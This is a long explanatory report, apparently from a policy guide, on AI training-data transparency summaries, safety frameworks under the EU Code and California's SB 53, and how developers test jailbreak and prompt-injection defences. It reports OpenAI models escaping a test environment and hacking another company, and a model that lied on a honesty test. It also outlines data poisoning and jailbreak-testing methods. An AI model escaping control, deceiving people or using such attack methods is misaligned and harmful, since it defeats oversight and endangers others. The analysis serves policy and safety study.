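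Most of the leading developers published summaries around 2 August, when fines became possible. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries that month. By early December, the lab's live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, of which the evaluators had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the evaluators could find none. Google had 14 of these, Anthropic six and OpenAI four.

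The list of missing summaries is preliminary. Some of the 46 models may share a summary with a related model, and others may have one that the researchers missed. They found OpenAI's summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than in its model documentation, and they found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident. Rightsholders who search less patiently may not find summaries that are this hard to locate.

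The grades below come from the tracker. The last column, from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, gives the usefulness score for the part of the form on crawled data.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Usefulness of crawled-data part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ (97%) | A+ (97%) | Not applicable |
| Pleias, Pleias 1.0 | A (94%) | A+ (97%) | 100% |
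| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ (86%) | A+ (96%) | 100% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B (75%) | C+ (73%) | 100% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ (66%) | D+ (47%) | 24% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ (60%) | C (53%) | 39% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C (58%) | D+ (49%) | 24% |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C (57%) | C (51%) | 39% |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C (53%) | D+ (48%) | 24% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ (43%) | D+ (41%) | 0% |

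Pleias is a small French company that trains on openly licensed material. None of the summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek scored above a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness.

Part of this gap comes from the form. The usefulness questions on crawled data did not apply to eight of the ten highest-ranked summaries. Small projects often take their web text from public collections, so they skip the fields where large developers lose the most points. But Pleias 1.0 kept its grades with those questions included. NVIDIA, one of the world's largest companies, got full marks for the usefulness of its crawling answers, so size alone does not explain the low scores.

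The large developers leave out similar information. In August, the evaluators found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl but not which of its dated editions they used, so a site owner could not look up what those editions contained. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that Anthropic named no other dataset and did not list the services from which it took user data. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them.

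### What an illustrator could learn from two summaries

Suppose an illustrator sells prints through her own website, and other sites have reposted some of her pictures. She wants to know whether two models were trained on her pictures.

She starts with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where she learns that OpenAI trained on more than a billion images and that its crawler is called GPTBot. Knowing the name, she can block the crawler's future visits and search her server's logs for past ones. A logged visit would not prove that OpenAI trained on what GPTBot collected.

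She cannot trace her work any further, because in the field for the most relevant domains OpenAI listed categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites, but no web addresses. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, as a source of text. She also cannot tell whether a picture library sold copies of her work to OpenAI. When asked whether it had commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked a box of its own marked "Other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

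Some answers also need careful reading. OpenAI dated its crawling from March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so its answer probably covers pages that someone else collected. It answered "no" to training on people's interactions with the model, then named ChatGPT and Codex as sources of user data under the next question. The "no" may be literally true, since the public had not used GPT-6 Astra before its release, but a ChatGPT user who stopped reading there would wrongly conclude that no user data was used. OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data, but didn't link to a summary for it. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, and the tracker has found a summary for only one.

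The Apertus summary gives her much more to work with. The Swiss National AI Institute named and linked six large image datasets, so she can search each one for her website's address and the addresses of sites that reposted her pictures. If she finds a match, she can check the published preparation code to see how the Institute filtered that dataset. She can also question the licences. The Institute lists one dataset, a subset of the large LAION collection of captioned web images, under a permissive software licence, but the people who compile such a collection cannot give away her rights in a picture.

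Even then, she has a strong lead but not proof, because later filtering may have removed the picture. Her work could also have reached the model through crawlers or synthetic data, and the summary's fields on both are blank.

### The developers' case for saying less

Trade secrecy is the most serious argument against disclosing sources. A developer that has found unusually good sources benefits when rivals don't know about them, and a ranked list of domains could save a competitor months of work. While the European Commission was still designing the template, Open Future (2024), a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to know. The Commission then built a compromise into the template, and a developer that leaves out the domain list departs from that compromise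 unilaterally. The success of Apertus is a weaker reply to the trade-secret argument than it looks, because the project gives its data away and so has no secret sources to protect.

Developers also fear lawsuits. *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*, published by Génération-NT, argued that disclosure could expose OpenAI and its competitors to a wave of copyright claims. It also reported that the companies cited technical complexity and an inability to trace every source. Legal exposure gives a company a real reason to stay quiet, but it cannot justify an exemption, because one purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. Blankvoort and colleagues answer the complexity objection by arguing that if small teams can complete the form, rich laboratories can too. Their argument is sound for fields such as the crawler's name or the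 edition of Common Crawl. It is less convincing when a developer has thousands of sources and poor records, although the developer was responsible for keeping those records.

A third worry is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text or images so that a model will learn something harmful from them. Someone who knows which sites a developer relies on knows where to plant the material, and could buy a listed domain after its owner lets it expire. The risk is greatest for sites that the developer will crawl again. However, attackers can already guess that every developer uses the most popular sites, and the summary comes out after training is over. A developer could reduce the risk further by reusing the copy it has already checked instead of downloading the page again.

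Licence agreements often contain confidentiality clauses, and a publisher may not want its rivals to know what it charged. The template already allows for this because it requires little more than a "yes", and that answer from OpenAI probably wouldn't have revealed the terms of any contract.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

xAI has taken the secrecy argument to court. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, it asked a federal judge to stop California's attorney general from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continues. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March 2026.

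xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. Much depended on the type of speech, because courts allow more compulsory disclosure in commerce. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use or rely on. xAI also claimed that California was trying to influence what its models say by targeting their data. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this. The remark about biased data that xAI had cited came from a labour federation that backed the bill, and no legislator had made it.

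xAI's other main argument was that its datasets are trade secrets and that forced publication would take its property without compensation. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general, because it had not shown how its data differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their California disclosures without going to court. xAI may have a stronger argument about timing, because AB 2013 covers systems released before the law existed, when developers had no warning that they would have to describe the data.

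xAI appealed. In July, California told the appeal court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and brought up recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had yet to rule ten days later.

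A loss on appeal would not end xAI's case. Bernal decided only that the company was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and it could still submit specific evidence about its datasets. AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

California's best defence of the law is that the disclosure covers datasets only in general terms, a point Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) stress in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, where they compare it to an ingredient label. More general disclosure leaves xAI with less to lose, but it also limits what an illustrator can learn. Popular AI points out that she might get the name of a source and a collection period to investigate, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

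### Checking a summary from outside

Outsiders can catch some errors by reading a developer's documents. Dates may conflict, as OpenAI's crawling period suggests, or the European and Californian documents may describe the same model differently. Website owners can also compare a developer's account of its crawler with their own server logs. These checks don't reveal a source that the developer left out of every document.

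Researchers can check more when they can open the dataset itself. Whitmer and Rashkovich cite the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The discovery became public only because outsiders could inspect the data. Most developers could not simply publish their data, since it contains other people's copyrighted work and personal information. They could instead offer a search service where a rightsholder could enter a domain or upload a picture to find out whether the training data contains it. This would disclose far less about the data mix than a full list, but users would have to trust that the index was complete.

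An outsider with no access to the data can still test the model. The simplest test is to give it the opening of a text and see whether it continues word for word. A subtler test compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability it assigns to similar text that it cannot have seen. A long verbatim match is good evidence that the text was in the training data, though the model may have learnt it from a copy on another site. Failure to find a match proves little, because models do not memorise most of their training data. Some developers also train against memorisation. For Apertus, the Institute excluded about one in every fifty tokens as prediction targets to keep the model from memorising long passages. This protects authors from having their work reproduced, but makes it harder for them to show that a developer used it.

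A publisher can get stronger evidence by preparing before a model is trained. It invents 1,000 sentences in the same style, picks one at random to put on its website and keeps the other 999 private. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the published sentence was not in the training data, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test requires probabilities for text that the user supplies, which many commercial services do not provide. It works only on models trained after the sentence is published, and a single sentence may have no measurable effect on a model even if the developer used the page.

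An independent auditor with access to the developer's records could check much more without reading everything. Suppose 1% of the training documents came from undeclared sources. A random sample of 300 documents would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The auditor could also recount the content from each domain to see whether the developer had listed the right domains. Both checks require the developer to have recorded where each document came from.

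A developer could still hide a whole dataset by leaving it out of the records it hands over. The auditor could check for this by using training compute to estimate how many tokens the model trained on. The example model used about 2.4 × 10^25 operations and has 200 billion parameters, so it must have trained on roughly 20 trillion tokens. If the developer's inventory accounted for only 12 trillion, the developer would have to explain the other 8 trillion. It might have trained on some of the text more than once, which its training logs should confirm. But compute estimates can be wrong by 30%, so this check would miss a hidden dataset of 1 trillion tokens, which could hold millions of books.

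## Writing the safety framework and the report on each model

Besides summarizing a model's training content, developers of the most capable models must explain what harm the model could do and why they consider it safe enough to release. They do this in a safety framework, which sets rules for all their models, and in a report on each model, which shows how they applied those rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code specifies in detail what Signatories should put in both, while SB 53 leaves much more to the developer.

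### What the Code requires in a framework

A Signatory first identifies its model's risks. It must always include the four the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

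The Signatory then gathers research, incident records and other outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", which makes it hard to compare different developers' estimates.

Next, the Signatory decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, its framework must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A Signatory whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a higher one. The framework also outlines the mitigations for each tier and explains how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable. The Signatory must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users may get round its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the Signatory must reduce it before going ahead.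 The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable, so each Signatory must set its own limit and justify it.

The framework must also say who is responsible for what. A Signatory can meet this duty by dividing the work as the Code suggests. A committee of the board oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors how well they do it. Someone such as the head of internal audit advises the board on whether the whole system works. This separation matters most just before a launch, when an executive whose product is late has a reason to accept weak evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

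A Signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text. If the developer of the example model notifies the Commission before the eight weeks of training begin, its framework will be due before training is half finished. The developer will therefore have to define its tiers before it knows which ones the finished model will reach. It can change the tiers later, but must give each update a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

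At least once a year after release, the Signatory reviews whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. The Signatory records every departure from the framework, with the reasons. Serious incidents or major changes in its models trigger an earlier review.

### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk with tiers, the developer must estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or probabilities, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Forecasts are useful because some mitigations, especially protection against theft of the weights, take much longer to build than a model takes to train.

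CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the AI Office and Signatories have discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast. Pooling could correct for one company's optimism, but an average can also obscure an early estimate. If four companies expect to reach a tier in 2029 and one expects to in 2027, the average falls in the second half of 2028, more than a year after the first model might arrive. The earliest credible estimate is more useful than the average for planning safeguards.

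Forecasts are among the few parts of a framework that outsiders could later check for accuracy, if developers published them. SB 53 does not require forecasts, and the Code requires a public summary of the framework only when it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What goes into the Model Report

In the Model Report, a Signatory applies the framework to one model. The Signatory describes how the model works, how it was trained, how people will use it, and which requests it should refuse. The most important part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. The Signatory must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and say who decided to release the model and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

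The supporting evidence includes all relevant test results, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, and a comparison of the risk with and without mitigations. The Signatory also describes the mitigations' known limitations, attaches any available reports from external evaluators, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did and whether the scores make sense. Five samples will reveal a widespread problem but may miss an occasional one. If the developer scored 5% of the answers wrongly, the chance that five samples would include at least one of those errors is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 60 samples, it would be about 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

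The Signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith, but the Signatory must still send an interim report with its reasons for release. The Code does not require the Signatory to wait for the Office's approval, so a model can reach the public before any official has read the full report. The Signatory must update the report after some later events.

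### One document for Brussels and Sacramento

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. The statute sets no minimum standard for most of them.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a model.

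| Part | Code of Practice | SB 53 | Can one text serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks as the statute defines them | Yes, if it covers both definitions |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Thresholds the developer chooses | Yes, if it meets the Code's stricter test |
| Mitigations | Outline for each tier | How the developer applies mitigations | Yes |
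| Tier forecasts | Required | Not required | Extra text for the EU |
| Use of standards and industry best practice | No separate item in the framework | Required | Extra text for California |
| Governance | Four kinds of responsibility | Internal governance practices | Yes |
| Internal use of models | Covered where it creates systemic risk | Section in the framework; regular summaries of risk assessments to the state, by default every three months | Yes for the framework; the summaries are separate |
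| Who reads the framework | AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary where necessary | Public gets the text, with redactions explained | Only if the developer is willing to publish everything |
| Changes | Changelog; AI Office gets the update within five business days | New text and justification published within 30 days of a material change | One changelog, two deadlines |
| Report on each model | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Separate documents drawing on the same evidence |

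METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how one document can draw on both the Code and SB 53, though most of it comes from the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. The full EU text may therefore contain material the public version lacks, such as tier forecasts, tiers for harmful manipulation and a list of mitigations for each tier.

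A developer that publishes its whole EU framework as its California framework may face penalties in California for breaking promises that only the EU required. The company would be safer giving the AI Office the details in confidence and publishing a less detailed version, but outsiders would then have less to check.

### One risk from scenario to release

Suppose the developer of the example model adopts OpenAI's tiers for CBRN risks. A Tier 1 model adds little to public information or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself complete the full engineering or synthesis process for a biological threat without human intervention.

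The developer writes a scenario in which someone with basic laboratory training tries to produce a known pathogen, fails repeatedly, and asks the model what went wrong. The scenario shows that the developer should test how well the model solves practical problems, since a model that only recites textbook facts would help that person much less.

The developer runs cheap automated tests first. A poor score can help rule out Tier 2, but a good score does not prove that the model has reached it. The example model scores well, so the developer runs a study with 100 novices on a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half use only tools from 2021, and the other half also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Ten of the 50 without the model succeed, compared with 17 of the 50 with it.

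The difference is 14 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +31 points, so the study is consistent with both no benefit and a large one. If the developer applies a safety margin, it treats the model as Tier 2 because it cannot rule out a large effect, whereas it might otherwise conclude that it had not shown any uplift and leave the model in Tier 1. OpenAI reports having chosen the more cautious classification in similar cases with its own models.

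The framework's Tier 2 mitigations then apply. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and strengthens protection of the weights. After testing these measures, it estimates the remaining risk again. If it plans to offer the model only through its own service, it may conclude the risk is acceptable and release the model. If it planned to publish the weights, the same study could lead it to decide against release, because anyone who downloaded the model could skip the filters and train away the refusals.

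The developer presents the study, the mitigations and its reasoning in the Model Report. It could also state that its justification would no longer hold if someone stole the weights or published a reliable way to bypass the filters.

### Promises that create liability

A company that breaks its own framework commits a civil violation of SB 53, not a crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The statute excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own rules might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming to have followed them, but still face one for breaking them.

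Precise wording makes a breach much easier to prove. Suppose a company promises not to release a Tier 2 model until an external evaluator has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. A timesheet showing 150 hours would prove a violation. If the company promises only "appropriate safeguards, informed by outside experts where useful", a violation would be almost impossible to prove, but the promise would give the public little reason for confidence.

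OpenAI's framework contains both kinds of promise. The company commits to reviewing the framework every year and publishing material changes within 30 days, both of which SB 53 requires anyway. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It says it "may solicit" input from outside experts, which doesn't commit it to consulting any.

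A developer can reduce its exposure without making its framework vague by writing exceptions into it in advance. In the 200-hour example, the framework could let a named committee approve a shorter test if the committee publishes its reasons with the transparency report. An approved shorter test would then comply with the framework, and readers would know about it.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

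The first public dispute came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

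OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and expert judgement, it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

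OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, but the company explained it publicly only in the safety report released with the model. A clarification before release would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI had not chosen the interpretation to fit the launch. The exception also depended on an ability the company could not measure well, so outsiders had no reliable way to check whether it applied.

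By September, the Frontier Governance Framework was in force, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied and pointed to the evaluations it had published under its Preparedness Framework.

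The Frontier Governance Framework weakens part of this allegation. In it, OpenAI promises to publish "details" of its assessments but does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the public text defines none for harmful manipulation. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had committed to different mitigations at each tier, but the public text does not list any.

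For cybersecurity, readers can make a good guess at the missing tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 3, its highest cyber tier, in almost the same terms. If Astra is at Tier 3, the Code requires OpenAI to define a higher tier.

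The allegation is strongest on loss of control. Under SB 53, a model evading its developer's control is a possible source of catastrophic risk, and the transparency report must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so publishing results under it would not cover that risk. OpenAI would have to show either that it summarised such an assessment elsewhere or that its framework did not require one for these models.

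In November, California sued OpenAI after the company's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

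The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A company with a vaguely worded SB 53 framework can therefore still face some claims about its safety promises.

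### How companies have revised their frameworks

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now separates its voluntary policy from its legal document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed outside the legal framework. In February 2026, Anthropic revised that policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so this is a critic's account.

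The thin compliance document fits the theory that liability discourages detailed promises. Anthropic probably dropped the pause commitment for another reason, because SB 53 no longer enforced the Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed competition, saying the company could not make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A strict promise can therefore distort the evidence as well as the wording of safety documents, because the people who assess a model know what a high rating would oblige the company to do.

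A general term in a safety framework can make it unclear when a promise applies. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promised new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. The 53-point increase looks material, but the promise didn't specify how large an increase had to be.

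xAI did put a number in its framework. In August 2025, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the conflict because the threshold and the score were both public. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it. Under the law today, a company with the same facts would have good reason to remove the number.

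SB 53 allows such changes. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its justification. The statute is unclear on whether the company can rely on the new rule before publishing it. If so, a company could relax a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. In the EU, the AI Office would receive the revised framework within five business days, but the public might not see it.

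### When a rival releases a riskier model

Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer change its safeguards if a competitor releases a capable model that may be unsafe. The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm when people can get the same dangerous help from another. The cautious company also loses customers to its less careful competitor and may lose influence over industry practice.

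The argument is weaker when several companies use it. Suppose a rival's model enables ten serious attacks a year, and another developer calculates that relaxing its own safeguards would add only two. If five developers make the same calculation, together they add ten and double the harm. Each company that relaxes its safeguards also gives the next one a new excuse. If the rival later fixes or withdraws its model, the danger will remain unless the others reverse their changes.

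A developer can also build a similar comparison into its tiers. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help novices could get from 2021 tools. If it used today's tools as the baseline, and those included a rival's unsafe model, its own model might appear to add no risk.

SB 53 excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots). A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

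The Code accepts some comparisons with other models. For example, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing it. But to release a model, a Signatory has to show that the model's own risks are acceptable, and it can't do that by pointing out that a rival has been reckless.

In July 2026, the AI Office told Signatories that they should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reported that the Office also set strict conditions on evidence and procedure. A developer that wants such a clause would be wise to define what counts as a comparable rival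 model, who must approve its use, which safeguards it will never relax, and when the exception ends.

### Comparing frameworks from outside

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have scored companies' frameworks against the Code measure by measure. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers for the campaign group graded companies' safety practices in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

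xAI and Mistral have both signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so a signature is a poor guide to how outsiders will rate a company's safety work. Their grades do not prove that they broke the Code, since the index uses its own criteria and the reviewers could not see confidential reports to the AI Office.

Even the AI Office, which can see those reports, has trouble comparing them, because each company defines its own tiers and acceptable risk. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the judgements behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Companies could still make different choices but would have to disclose them. In the biological example, one developer might treat an interval of −3 to +31 points as a reason for caution, while another might treat it as a failure to find any effect.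 Each would have to state which rule it used.

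## Testing whether safety mitigations work

The developer of the example model put it in Tier 2 for biological risk and still wants to release it, relying on refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Before the developer can call the remaining risk acceptable, it has to show that these mitigations would stop someone trying to defeat them. The Code sets a standard for the tests, while SB 53 sets none but requires large frontier developers to describe how they review their mitigations.

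Under the European Commission's Code, safety mitigations must hold up against deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The more a release decision depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the Signatory must test it. The example developer must test its biology filter thoroughly because it could not justify the release without it, while a developer whose model has little knowledge of biology can test its filter lightly. Signatories must also consider whether anyone has already got around a mitigation and how likely it is to become less effective.

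The Code sets quality standards for the tests too. Results must be accurate in the test setting, which requires large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. They must also be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests.

Testers must also bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation, and must be at least as good at it as the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 63% of a set of questions on practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The lower score reflects both the model's knowledge and its refusal training, so it could badly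 understate what someone would get after bypassing that training.

Developers' published elicitation methods vary, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares those of eight companies with the Code's requirement. Anthropic, for example, reported results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from tests that allowed five attempts at some weapons-related tasks. This is closer to real misuse than a single attempt, because a person who gets a useless answer can ask again.

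### The claim and the attacker

The example developer could claim that a person with basic laboratory training who spends a working week trying to get round the safeguards has less than a 5% chance of obtaining sustained help with a biological weapon. From this claim, testers know whom to imitate, how long to try and what counts as a failure. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is a poor claim to test because it specifies no attacker and no failure rate.

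The choice of attacker to test against depends on how the harm would happen. For known pathogens, OpenAI assumes that a novice would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer slipping past one safeguard than about lasting access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, makes a similar distinction. His team looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work consistently across the many exchanges that a harmful project requires.

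For cyberattacks, OpenAI assesses whole operations, because a user can spread individually harmless steps over several sessions and accounts. A test that scores one prompt at a time would miss such an attack.

These assumptions require their own evidence. If an expert needs only one missing fact to do serious harm, a safeguard that just prevents sustained help would pass its test but wouldn't stop that expert.

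### Testing the whole service

OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters that protect the public service. These tests help measure how robust the model itself is, but an attacker faces the complete system, so the developer also has to test that.

A developer can't work out the combined failure rate of its safety layers from separate tests of each one. Suppose a model answers 10% of disguised dangerous requests, and its filter misses 5% of them. If these failures were independent, 0.5% of requests would get past both. But wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter. In the worst case, the model answers every request the filter misses, and the combined rate is 5%, ten times the rate for independent failures.

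The developer should also test every route to the model. A filter on its chat website doesn't cover business customers who reach the model through a programming interface, unless the developer installs it there too. Mitigations can also fail in new languages, in long conversations, or when the model uses tools such as web browsing.

Testers also need to measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. A filter that rejected every biology question would get a perfect safety score, but the developer would soon have to loosen it, and the score would no longer apply. Partly for this reason, OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers, and it reports that Astra improved on both.

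### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, but a rate of 1% would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

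If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer with 300 clean results therefore hasn't ruled out that an attacker who makes 100 attempts would probably succeed. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 5,800 test attempts with no successful attack.

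Published scores can hide this difference, so readers should check whether a figure refers to one attempt or to a whole attack made up of many attempts. On OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19% of the time.

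Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Three hundred versions of one prompt aren't independent, because a safeguard that blocks one version will probably block the rest. Real attackers' attempts aren't independent either, because they read the model's answers, drop what fails and build on what nearly worked. Their hundredth attempt may therefore be much more likely to succeed than their first.

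### Tests with attackers that adapt

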